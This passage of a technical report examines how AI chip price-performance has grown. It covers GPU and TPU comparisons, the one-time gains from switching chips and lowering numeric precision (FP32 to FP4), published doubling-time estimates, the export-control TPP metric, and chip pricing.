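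Two engineering changes made this possible. The first GPU program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s, on cards capable of more than a trillion, because each unit in the network took input from a different small part of the image, which left the resulting matrix mostly zeros. Altering the network slightly so that groups of units took input from the same part turned the work into many small, dense matrix products and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s. The second change was to link the machines with InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers. Copying one gigabyte of weights between machines over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, while the GPU could process an image in milliseconds.

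The Register (2013), citing *Wired*, reported that Google's machines cost around $1 million and the GPU system around $20,000. The $20,000 cannot cover all 16 servers, because their 64 cards alone would have cost more than $25,000 at the price of over $400 each given in SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*. It presumably refers to the three-machine version, which would then have cost about one-fiftieth as much as Google's machines for the same job.

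Cheaper arithmetic explains only a small part of that factor of 50. If Google's cores were as fast as those in the i7-960, which reach about 23.5 billion FLOP/s each on matrix multiplication, the 16,000 cores could do about 375 trillion FLOP/s in total, compared with about 12 trillion for the 12 GPUs. The GPU system would then have had only about 1.6 times the cluster's capacity per dollar. (The cards alone, without servers or networking, would have had over six times.) Google got a similar result with 30 times the GPU system's computing power, so its cluster must have wasted most of its capacity, probably in coordinating 1,000 machines over a slower network. The experiment shows how much a developer gains by packing arithmetic into a few well-connected machines, which GPUs make possible, but it would overstate the GPU system's advantage in FLOP/s per dollar by a factor of more than ten.

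### What Google measured with the TPU

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell server CPU and one of the two chips on an Nvidia K80 card, all in Google's data centres in 2015. They ran six of Google's neural networks, which represented 95% of its demand for inference.

The TPU was on average 14.5 times as fast as the CPU across the six networks, or 29 times when weighted by how often Google used each one. It ranged from 1.2 times as fast on one network for handling sequences to 71 times on one for images. The GPU was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as the CPU.

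The GPU did poorly mostly because Google's services had to answer users quickly, within seven milliseconds for one of the networks. GPUs are most efficient with large batches, but large batches take longer, so the K80 had to run that network at 37% of its best speed. Google also left off a setting that raises the K80's clock speed, because the extra heat would have meant fewer cards per server. Training has no such deadline, and Google bought GPUs for training at the time. The K80's result is therefore weak evidence of its value for training. The TPU's lead does not apply to training either, because the first TPU could not train networks in practice, although later versions could.

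Google did not publish what it paid for these chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used electricity as a stand-in, arguing that power use correlates with the total cost of owning a server. Per watt, a server with TPUs did 17 to 34 times as much work as one with only CPUs, and 14 to 16 times as much as one with GPUs. These figures include the power used by the CPU that every such server needs to run the rest of the program. Without it, the TPU's advantage over the CPU rises to 41 to 83 times. The ratios suggest that Google met its tenfold target on cost, though a buyer without Google's volume could not have designed a chip so cheaply. The electricity figures also leave out the price of the chip, which for a commercial GPU includes the seller's profit.

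The TPU averaged 21 trillion operations per second on these networks, less than a quarter of its peak, mainly because its memory could not supply weights fast enough.

### CPUs with vector and matrix units

CPU designers also adopted parallel arithmetic. One i7-960 instruction could handle four FP32 numbers. Intel's 2017 server chips have AVX-512 instructions, which handle 512 bits, or sixteen FP32 numbers. Dai lists these instructions among the changes that made CPUs better at deep learning. In 2023 Intel gave its server CPUs matrix units that multiply small blocks of low-precision numbers, much as a tensor core does.

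These additions narrowed the gap between CPUs and the ordinary parts of a GPU. Google's Haswell CPU had a peak of 1.3 trillion FLOP/s at FP32, and the slightly smaller K80 chip had 2.8 trillion at the clock speed Google used. That is about twice as much, whereas the GTX 280 had three to nine times as much as the i7-960. Two years later the V100's tensor cores opened a new gap, which a forecaster looking only at CPUs' wide vectors would have missed.

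SPEC scores reflect little of this, because a matrix unit does little to speed up programs that rarely multiply matrices. A developer running neural networks on the newest CPUs could therefore see faster progress than the scores suggest, but still be well behind one who had switched to GPUs.

### One jump, then a yearly rate

A change of chip raises price-performance by a fixed factor, J. Afterwards the new chips improve at their own yearly rate, so t years after the change:

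FLOP/s per dollar = CPU level at the switch × J × 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time of the new kind of chip. If J is 4, as the tests of GPUs on FP32 matrix multiplication suggest, the switch is worth two doublings, or four years of progress at a two-year doubling time. It arrives all at once and never repeats. A developer who already uses GPUs cannot gain it again.

Counting the one-time gain from switching chips as part of the steady growth rate gives badly wrong forecasts. Suppose the switch multiplies price-performance by ten, and the new chips' price-performance then doubles every 2.5 years. After seven years the new chips have improved about 7-fold, so the total gain is 70-fold. An analyst who compared the old CPU with the latest GPU and treated the whole gain as steady growth would calculate a doubling time of about 1.1 years. Using that rate to forecast the next 12 years would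 give a gain of well over 1,000-fold, while the chips' real rate would give 28-fold.

The jump came in several steps. Researchers moved to GPUs from about 2009, Google deployed TPUs in 2015 and Nvidia added tensor cores in 2017. The later steps fall within the data on GPUs and AI accelerators, where they look like unusually fast yearly progress. They are still one-time gains, because designers can remove the same overhead only once. On Horowitz's figures, going from one multiplication per instruction to millions cuts the energy per multiplication from about 74 picojoules to about 4, an 18-fold saving at most, and going from 32 to millions cuts it by only about a third. Once control logic takes up only 2% of the chip, as in the TPU, further gains have to come from smaller transistors, fewer bits per number, better use of memory or lower profit margins.

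A forecast that extends a CPU trend leaves out both the jump and the gains from specialised circuits.

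## How much did lower-precision arithmetic add?

AI chips got faster between 2012 and 2024 partly because engineers used fewer bits for each number. Each halving of the bits has roughly doubled a chip's peak speed, so the three halvings from FP32 to FP4 have raised it about eightfold. Developers now use much of this gain in training. They began moving from FP32 to 16-bit formats around 2017, DeepSeek trained a large model mostly in FP8 in 2024, and Nvidia trained one mostly in FP4 in 2026. Little further gain remains, because a number cannot shrink much below four bits and a model trained with fewer bits needs more weights to reach the same quality.

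### What the bits do

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the mantissa bits hold the digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

The number 6.5 is 110.1 in binary, or 1.101 × 2^2, so its mantissa is 101 followed by zeros and its exponent is 2. The format does not store the 1 before the point because every number has it except zero and a few very small numbers, which follow a separate rule. Extra exponent bits extend the range of numbers a format can hold, and extra mantissa bits put neighbouring numbers closer together.

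| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | 10/3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.33333325 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 3.33398 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.328125 |
| FP8, range version (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3.5 |
| FP8, precision version (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits so that it can match the range of FP32. BF16's relative precision is about 0.8%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

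### What a halving saves

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. As in long multiplication, it multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other. A mantissa has m stored bits plus an implicit leading 1, so this takes (m + 1)² one-bit products: 576 for FP32, 121 for FP16, 64 for BF16, 16 for E4M3 and 4 for FP4.

Real circuits follow this rule fairly closely. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, lists the area and energy of each operation on chips with 45-nanometre transistors in his slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). An FP32 multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometres and an FP16 multiplier 1,640. That is a ratio of 4.7, close to the 4.8 that the count of one-bit products predicts. Energy falls a little less, from 3.7 picojoules to 1.1, according to figures Dally takes from Horowitz.

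Lower precision saves less energy on the other operations. An addition takes 0.9 picojoules in FP32 and 0.4 in FP16, and the energy to move a number is proportional to its number of bits. Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory takes 5 picojoules, so reading 16 should take about 2.5. One read, one multiplication and one addition therefore take 9.6 picojoules in FP32 and 4.0 in FP16, a 2.4-fold saving. If the number comes from main memory, where reading 32 bits takes 640 picojoules, the saving is almost exactly twofold.

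Peak speeds also double each time the number of bits is halved. Slides from a talk Dally gave to the ACM, a society for computing professionals, list the dense peak of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 and 1,248 trillion at 4. If a chip quadrupled its operations with each halving, it would need twice as many bits per second from memory to keep its circuits busy. One recent exception is Nvidia's GB300, which runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, up from twice as fast on the earlier GB200.

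### Why training survives rounding

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, so rounding errors that go up as often as down mostly cancel. If 4,096 positive products of similar size are each off by about 1% at random, their sum is off by only about 0.016%. A little more random noise also does limited harm to training, because each step already estimates the gradient (how much the model's error would change if each weight changed) from a small random sample of data.

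Rounding errors don't cancel out if they lean in one direction or if small numbers round to zero. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Baidu and Nvidia researchers, addressed these problems in FP16 by using that format for most of the computation and keeping a few sensitive quantities in FP32.

Mixed-precision training keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, makes an FP16 copy for each training step and adds the updates to the master copy. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. A hundred such updates would bring the weight to 1.01 in FP32 but wouldn't change it in FP16. When researchers trained a Mandarin speech model without the FP32 copy, its relative accuracy fell by 80%. They also found that some networks needed FP32 for the running totals in matrix multiplication.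 The V100's tensor cores can keep these totals in FP32.

The third safeguard, loss scaling, protects small gradients. FP16's smallest positive number is 2^−24, about 6 × 10^−8. SSD, a network that finds objects in photographs, had many gradients below that, and in plain FP16 its training diverged. A gradient of 2^−26 shows how the fix works:

1. The program multiplies the loss, the number that measures the model's error, by 8, or 2^3.
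2. By the chain rule of calculus, every gradient calculated from the loss also grows eightfold. This one becomes 2^−23, which FP16 can hold.
3. The program converts the gradient to FP32 and divides it by 8, which gives exactly 2^−26 again.
4. It uses that value to update the FP32 weights.

With a factor of 8, SSD scored 77.1%, against 76.9% when trained entirely in FP32. That factor preserves gradients down to 2^−27, and the smaller ones that vanished evidently did not matter. If the factor is too large, some scaled gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite, so software adjusts it during training. A typical program starts at 2^15, skips the update and lowers the factor after an overflow, and raises it after a long run without one.

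Using these methods, Narang and colleagues trained six image classifiers to within 0.3 percentage points of their FP32 accuracy. BF16 later removed the need for loss scaling because it has the same exponent range as FP32 (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

### Eight bits

Nvidia's H100 offered FP8 arithmetic from 2022, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that no open-source large model had used it for training before DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that all three matrix products in each ordinary layer ran in FP8, which in theory is twice as fast as BF16. The attention operations, input and output layers, normalisation steps and master weights stayed in BF16 or FP32.

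FP8 has so little range that programs have to rescale numbers to fit. The usual method scales a whole matrix by its largest entry, so one outlier can push the other entries towards zero. DeepSeek instead gave every run of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and every 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale factor. It also found that the tensor cores of its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits in the running totals, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in sums of 4,096 products. It solved this by copying the partial totals to FP32 registers every 128 steps.

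In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens (word fragments), the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 run, a difference DeepSeek attributes to the ordinary randomness of training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024, later updated), a study of FP8's effect on training stability, cites the need for such custom code as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods had not become economically viable. At least for open models, the training speedup from FP8 came about two years after the H100 went on sale.

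### Four bits

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes, so it depends heavily on scaling. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, every 16 numbers share an FP8 scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. Suppose the largest number in a group is 0.9 and the group also contains −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. The scale factor is 0.9 divided by FP4's largest magnitude, 6, which gives 0.15. Dividing the four numbers by 0.15 gives 6, −2.07, 0.8 and 0.27, which round to 6, −2, 1 and 0.5 and convert back to 0.9, −0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. An outlier of 9 in the same group would raise the scale factor to 1.5, and the four numbers would convert back to 0.75, 0, 0 and 0.

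Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes two main remedies for such errors. Before one of the matrix products, the program multiplies both inputs by a matrix of plus and minus ones. This spreads each outlier over 16 numbers, and the added matrix cancels out in the product. The program also rounds gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so 2.3 becomes 2 with 70% probability and 3 with 30%, which averages to 2.3. Training still diverged when every layer ran in FP4, so the engineers kept about 16% of the layers in BF16.

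Nvidia's largest test of low-precision training is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion weights pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. The table compares the loss in this and other low-precision runs with the loss at higher precision.

| Model | Format | Tokens | Compared with | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's two test models | FP8 | about 1 trillion | BF16 run | below 0.25% |
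| Nvidia, 12 billion weights | NVFP4 | 10 trillion | FP8 run | below 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 run | below 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 run | below 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | NVFP4 | 20 trillion | short BF16 continuations | below 0.4% on average |

The Ultra figure looks best but comes from the weakest comparison. Nvidia copied the partly trained model at three points, continued training each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and measured the difference. These runs were too short to show how a model trained in BF16 from the start would have done.

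The two middle-sized Nemotron results come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), who combined the best parts of several FP4 methods. Their improved method still diverged on the 8-billion-weight model after 300 billion tokens when every layer ran in FP4. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments, which make up much of the FP4 literature, are therefore poor evidence about long training runs. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), for instance, uses small simulated runs to test FP4 in part of the attention calculation, and it leaves the most sensitive products in BF16.

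By Amdahl's law, the layers that stay in BF16 limit the gain in speed. If they account for 15% of the arithmetic and the rest runs four times as fast, as on the GB200, the total speed-up over BF16 is

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) ≈ 2.8

Using FP8 throughout would give a speedup of 2, so moving from FP8 to FP4 adds a factor of only 1.4. On the GB300, where FP4 runs six times as fast as BF16, the factor is 1.7. Part of that gain is needed to close the gap in loss. For example, if doubling the compute cut a model's loss by 5%, closing a 1% gap would take about 15% more compute.

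FP4 training is not yet standard. DeepSeek still used its FP8 training system for its next major model, and adapted some of the weights to FP4 only in post-training, to make the model cheaper to run (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

### Nvidia's thousandfold

Dally's 2023 slides contain the best-known estimate of how much number formats contributed. They show peak speed on a single chip rising about 1,000-fold, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the 2012 K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100, and split the gain into four factors. He updated the breakdown in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) to include the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

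| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions, such as tensor cores | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip | | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

This is Nvidia's own account of its products. It covers peak speed but not price, and the company's blog post *Heeding Huang's Law* presents the thousandfold gain as one in inference. The last factor comes from Nvidia selling two joined chips as one B200. Dally admitted in a talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), that this was cheating a little. Efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same 12 years, a quarter as much as speed.

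The chart also mixes precisions. The K20X figure is for FP32 and the V100 figure is for FP16. The H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and includes an extra doubling that requires half of the weights to be zero. At FP32, the V100's ordinary units are only four times as fast as the K20X, while the chart shows a 32-fold difference.

The Next Platform, a trade publication, attributes a factor of 4 in the same thousandfold gain to precision and a factor of 100 to chip architecture. Dally's factor of 16 for precision comes from the circuitry a multiplier needs, which falls about fourfold with each halving of the bits. The Next Platform's 4 matches what an owner gains by switching formats on one chip, as the A100's peak speeds show, and is more useful for forecasting training compute. Removing it and the factor for sparsity leaves a gain of about 125-fold over the decade. That includes a factor of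 12.5 from complex instructions, which is also a one-time gain.

Dally's method also gives less than a factor of four for the latest halving of precision, from 8 bits to FP4. His factor for number formats only doubles, from 16 to 32, although in the Singapore talk he described that step as worth almost a factor of four.

### What fewer bits cost in quality

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits to measure the cost. They found that rounding acts like removing weights. A model with N weights, trained at P bits, performs like a full-precision model with this many:

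effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The expression is cubed because weights, activations and attention each lose accuracy. Kumar and colleagues assume that training cost is proportional to the number of weights (N) × the precision in bits (P) × the amount of data, so for a given budget and dataset, halving the bits allows twice as many weights. The best precision, about 1.9γ, maximises (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits, which implies that γ is about 4, the value used in the table.

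| Bits | Share of weights that remain effective | Weights needed to match 16 bits | Effective weights for the same compute (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1× | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.5× | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.7× | 1.07 |
| 3 | 15% | 6.4× | 0.83 |

Going from 16 bits to 8 helps, but going on to 4 loses most of the benefit, and 3 bits is worse than 16. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the move to lower precision may have to stop before going below 4 bits.

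The best precision depends on the rounding method and the chip. The study used simple integer rounding, and only in the forward pass. *QuEST* (2025) used a better method and found that around 4 bits was best. *Quartet* (2025) fitted a similar law that includes the backward pass, and it suggests that FP4 might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3, which Meta trained in BF16. Dally claims that NVFP4 is about as accurate as a 6-bit format. If so, and if the same tricks would not improve FP8, Kumar's formula would give FP4 about 45% more effective weights than FP8 for the same computing time on a GB200.

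*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) is less optimistic, reporting that Kumar-style laws fit low-precision floating-point runs poorly, that additional training data eventually harms a low-precision model, and that the best precision rises with computing power. If that holds at full scale, the largest training runs need the most bits. The late divergence that Agrusa and colleagues saw is consistent with this. Nemotron 3 Ultra is evidence against it, because the gap in loss at the start of each BF16 continuation was nearly the same after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens (0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25%). However, Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision. Kumar's runs used at most 26 billion tokens, so they can't show whether the largest runs need more bits.

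Using fewer bits reduces quality less when a developer only runs a finished model. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the model scored 83.73% in BF16, 83.63% in FP8 and 83.33% in NVFP4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), seven of 13 scores fell after the move from BF16 to NVFP4, four rose and two stayed the same. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, on a test of command-line tasks.

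### How much is left

A developer who trains in FP8 today has one proven halving of precision left, to FP4, for a gain of 1.4 to 1.7 times by the estimates above. Going from FP4 to one bit would take two more halvings, which would add a factor of four if speed doubled each time and quality did not drop, but Kumar's formula suggests that quality would drop badly.

The energy savings also shrink as precision falls. At FP32, a multiplication and a read from on-chip memory use similar amounts of energy, but at 8 bits an integer multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules and the read about 1.25, six times as much. Making multiplication more efficient therefore saves little, and the energy of the read falls only in proportion to the number of bits. Dally's preferred next step is to store numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition and cuts the worst rounding error at 4 bits from 13%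 to 9%. That would improve accuracy but wouldn't reduce the number of bits to read.

Lower precision doubled peak speed three times over the 12 years in Dally's chart, or a quarter of a doubling a year. If speed at the lowest precision each chip supports doubles every two years, half of that growth comes from number formats. The doubling time would then lengthen to four years once the formats stop shrinking, unless other improvements speed up.

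## How fast has the price-performance of GPUs and AI chips risen?

Published estimates of how long GPU price-performance takes to double range from 1.3 to about five years, mostly because researchers measured speed in different number formats. In FP32 on a chip's ordinary units, speed per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since 2006. In FP16 with tensor cores, it has doubled about every two years, the rate usually associated with Moore's law. The shortest estimates also count the move to FP8 and FP4, and the longest are based on retail prices of consumer graphics cards.

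### The estimates side by side

Most of the studies use the same method. They plot FLOP/s per dollar against time and fit an exponential curve, which is a straight line in logarithms:

ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year

The doubling time is then 0.693 / b. Estimates differ in the chips, prices and kind of FLOP that go into the equation.

In 2017 AI Impacts used launch prices and peak FP32 speeds from Wikipedia for Nvidia and AMD GPUs to estimate that the best price-performance on sale improved tenfold every 10 to 16 years. As a check, it used archived copies of a value-for-money ranking by Passmark, a firm that publishes speed tests, and got a tenfold gain every 12 years. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used 38,138 Passmark price records for 352 GPUs and found that a tenfold gain took about 17 years in FP32, 10 years in FP16, and 5 years in FP16 fused multiply-adds,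 the operation that tensor cores perform.

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs on the list that researchers had used to train notable machine-learning models, and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month.

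Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 chips used by AI developers, 33 of which had usable prices. It found that price-performance in FP32 doubled every 2.1 years, compared with every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. When Epoch AI later released its hardware database, it reported that the price-performance of leading AI chips improved by 30% a year.

Three estimates from 2026 include tensor cores. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found prices for 68. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, refitted Epoch's data twice, using each chip's speed at FP16 and then at its lowest precision. Epoch AI estimated the performance buyers got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, measuring performance as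 speed multiplied by the number of bits.

The last two rows of the table are for comparison. Huang's law is named after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years.

| Source | Chips | Speed counted | Doubling time, years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | FP32 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 15 to 26% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 352 GPUs, 2011–2020 | FP32 | 5.1 | 15% |
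| Same | 2015–2020 only | FP16 | 3.0 | 26% |
| Same | 2015–2020 only | FP16 fused multiply-add | 1.5 | 58% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 2.46 | 33% |
| Same | 26 used in machine learning | FP32 | 2.07 | 40% |
| Same | best value each month | FP32 | 2.95 | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | 2.1 | 39% |
| Epoch AI, hardware database | leading AI chips | FP32 or FP16 | 2.6 | 30% |
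| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32, with tensor cores | 2.5 | 31% |
| Same | same | FP16, with tensor cores | 2.0 | 41% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | data-centre GPUs | FP16, with tensor cores | 1.9 | 43% |
| Same | same | lowest precision each supports | 1.3 | 69% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | purchases of 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | speed × bits | 1.7 | 49% |
| Moore's law, popular version | | | 2 | 41% |
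| Huang's law | Nvidia GPUs | speed, ignoring price | 1.1 | 90% |

Epoch reports that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which doubles it in 2.6 years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* instead reports a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given speed, based on the same Epoch dataset. If the cost falls to 0.7 of its old level, a dollar buys 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much, which is a rise of 43% a year and a doubling in 1.9 years.

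### Precision and tensor cores

The choice of number format can affect measured performance as much as a decade of hardware progress. Nvidia's H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 on its ordinary units and 990 trillion in FP16 on its tensor cores, about 15 times as much. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, price-performance takes almost ten years to rise 15-fold.

The H100 gains an unusual amount of speed from 8-bit integers. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that AI chips averaged about 8 times their FP32 speed in FP16 on tensor cores, 13 times in 8-bit integers and 18 times in 4-bit integers. It put the H100's 8-bit gain at 30 times. A later version by Epoch AI puts that gain at 59 times and the average FP16 gain at 11 times. The H100's dense 8-bit speed is 1,980 trillion operations per second, about 30 times its FP32 speed of 67 trillion, so the 59-fold figure presumably includes the extra doubling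 that Nvidia claims for sparse matrices.

An FP32 trend therefore leaves out most of the performance AI buyers have been paying for. The GPU with the best FP32 price-performance in the 2023 study was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Its FP32 speed of 61 trillion FLOP/s is close to the H100's, but the H100 is about eight times as fast as the Radeon in FP16. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart built on Epoch's data, still uses FP32, with a note that real performance may be higher because modern training uses lower precision.

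Measuring in FP16 creates the opposite problem, because some of the growth is a one-time shift in how designers use the chip. AI Impacts noted in 2020 that every GPU that did FP16 arithmetic also used silicon for FP32 units, so the fast fall in the price of FP16 performance might have been a "catching up" effect as designers gave FP16 more of the space.

Epoch disagrees with Del Sozzo and colleagues mainly about how to treat that shift. Epoch fits separate trends for ordinary units and tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster on each chip, arguing that the two compete for the same area, and they use FP32 speed for the years before Nvidia had FP16 units. Before dividing by price, FP16 speed grows 62% a year by their method and 36% a year in Epoch's data.

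The pooled trend describes better what a buyer could get in each year, and is the right one for judging an old forecast. As a guide to the future it is probably too fast. Suppose that the arrival of FP16 and tensor cores was worth a one-time factor of eight, Epoch's average in 2023. Spread evenly over the 18 years of the study, that adds about 12% a year:

8^(1/18) ≈ 1.12

Removing the eightfold gain from the 41% annual growth in FP16 speed per dollar leaves about 25% a year, a doubling time of roughly three years. The true figure could be lower, because a regression gives extra weight to a jump in the middle of its period. It could also be higher, because part of the eightfold gain came from steady improvement in tensor cores after 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, because lower precision and joining two chips into one product may soon yield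 less.

### Total Processing Performance

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is an attempt to put all formats on one scale. The US Department of Commerce uses it to decide which chips companies need permission to export:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For a chip that supports several formats, TPP is the highest result, calculated without sparsity. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above one of the regulatory thresholds, 4,800.

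The H100's TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840 in FP16 and 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 in 8-bit integers. Its speed doubles when the bits halve, so using shorter numbers does not raise its TPP. The tensor cores account for its high score, since the ordinary FP32 units reach only 67 × 32 = 2,144.

The precision adjustment breaks down when halving the number of bits more than doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's GB300 does 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 5,000 trillion in FP8, so its TPP is 40,000 in both formats. In FP4 it does 15,000 trillion, three times its FP8 speed, so its official TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. FP4 therefore raises the chip's precision-adjusted performance by 50%, although few developers train in that format.

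### One pair of chips, measured six ways

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, released in August 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100, released in April 2016. By the same estimate, the GB300 has about 200 times the TPP and costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation. The P100 belongs to Nvidia's first generation of data-centre GPUs with FP16 units, and the GB300 is an upgraded version of the Blackwell design Nvidia launched in 2024. Epoch's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300, and therefore about $7,700 for the P100 in 2025 dollars.

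The speeds for a recalculation come from Epoch AI's chip-by-chip list. TF32 in the table is a 19-bit format that Nvidia's tensor cores use in place of FP32. Speeds are dense peaks in trillions of FLOP/s, except in the TPP row.

| How speed is measured | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per real dollar | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units on both | 9.3 | 80 | 8.6× | 1.6× | about 15 |
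| FP32 on the P100, TF32 on the GB300 | 9.3 | 1,200 | 129× | 23× | 2.1 |
| FP16 on both | 19 | 2,500 | 132× | 24× | 2.0 |
| TPP | 300 | 60,000 | 200× | 37× | 1.8 |
| FP32 on the P100, FP8 on the GB300 | 9.3 | 5,000 | 538× | 98× | 1.4 |
| Lowest precision of each (FP16, FP4) | 19 | 15,000 | 789× | 144× | 1.3 |

The price-performance of the same two products, at the same two prices, improved 1.6-fold or 144-fold depending on the measure. FP32 performance on ordinary units understates progress, making it seem to have almost stopped, because Nvidia put its extra transistors elsewhere. The bottom row overstates progress because it treats an FP4 operation as equal to an FP16 one, and FP4 training needs extra weights or higher-precision layers to reach the same quality.

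The FP16 row and the FP32-to-FP8 row are the most useful for forecasting training compute. A developer in 2016 would normally have trained in FP32, while one who adopted DeepSeek's methods by 2025 could do most of the arithmetic in FP8 and got 98 times as many peak operations per dollar. A factor of about 24 was available at constant precision, and the other factor of four came from shortening the numbers from 32 bits to 8.

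The TPP row differs from the FP16 row only because the GB300 is unusually fast in FP4. If its TPP were 40,000, the gain per dollar would be 24-fold, the same as in FP16.

### Prices

AI chips have got faster much more quickly than they have got cheaper per unit of speed, because their prices have risen. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew 14.8% a year. Dividing the growth in FP16 speed by the growth in price gives the growth per dollar:

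1.623 / 1.148 ≈ 1.41

The speed of each year's fastest GPU grew faster than that of GPUs as a whole, but its price rose 22.7% a year, so its speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly. The average list price of a new Intel desktop CPU, by contrast, fell from 2000 to 2013.

The measured trend also depends on which price a researcher uses. AI Impacts compared two for consumer cards. FP32 price-performance rose tenfold in 12.5 years at launch prices, but took 17 years at "active" prices, those at which sellers on Amazon, Newegg and eBay offered the cards over time. Starting the launch-price series in 2011, as in the active data, lengthened its figure only to 13.5 years. The active figure was still 16 years when AI Impacts stopped the series at the end of 2016, so the rise in card prices that cryptocurrency miners caused in 2017 doesn't explain the slow trend. AI Impacts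 preferred the active figure because active prices are closer to what people paid.

For data-centre chips there may be no public price at all. Nvidia seldom announces one, and large customers negotiate in bulk, which is why Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis. Epoch has used several substitutes:

- Its 30%-a-year figure, as Epoch AI explains, takes the cost of a whole Nvidia server with eight GPUs and divides by eight. That includes the networking hardware a buyer needs anyway, and Epoch corrects it with a producer price index for the data industry.
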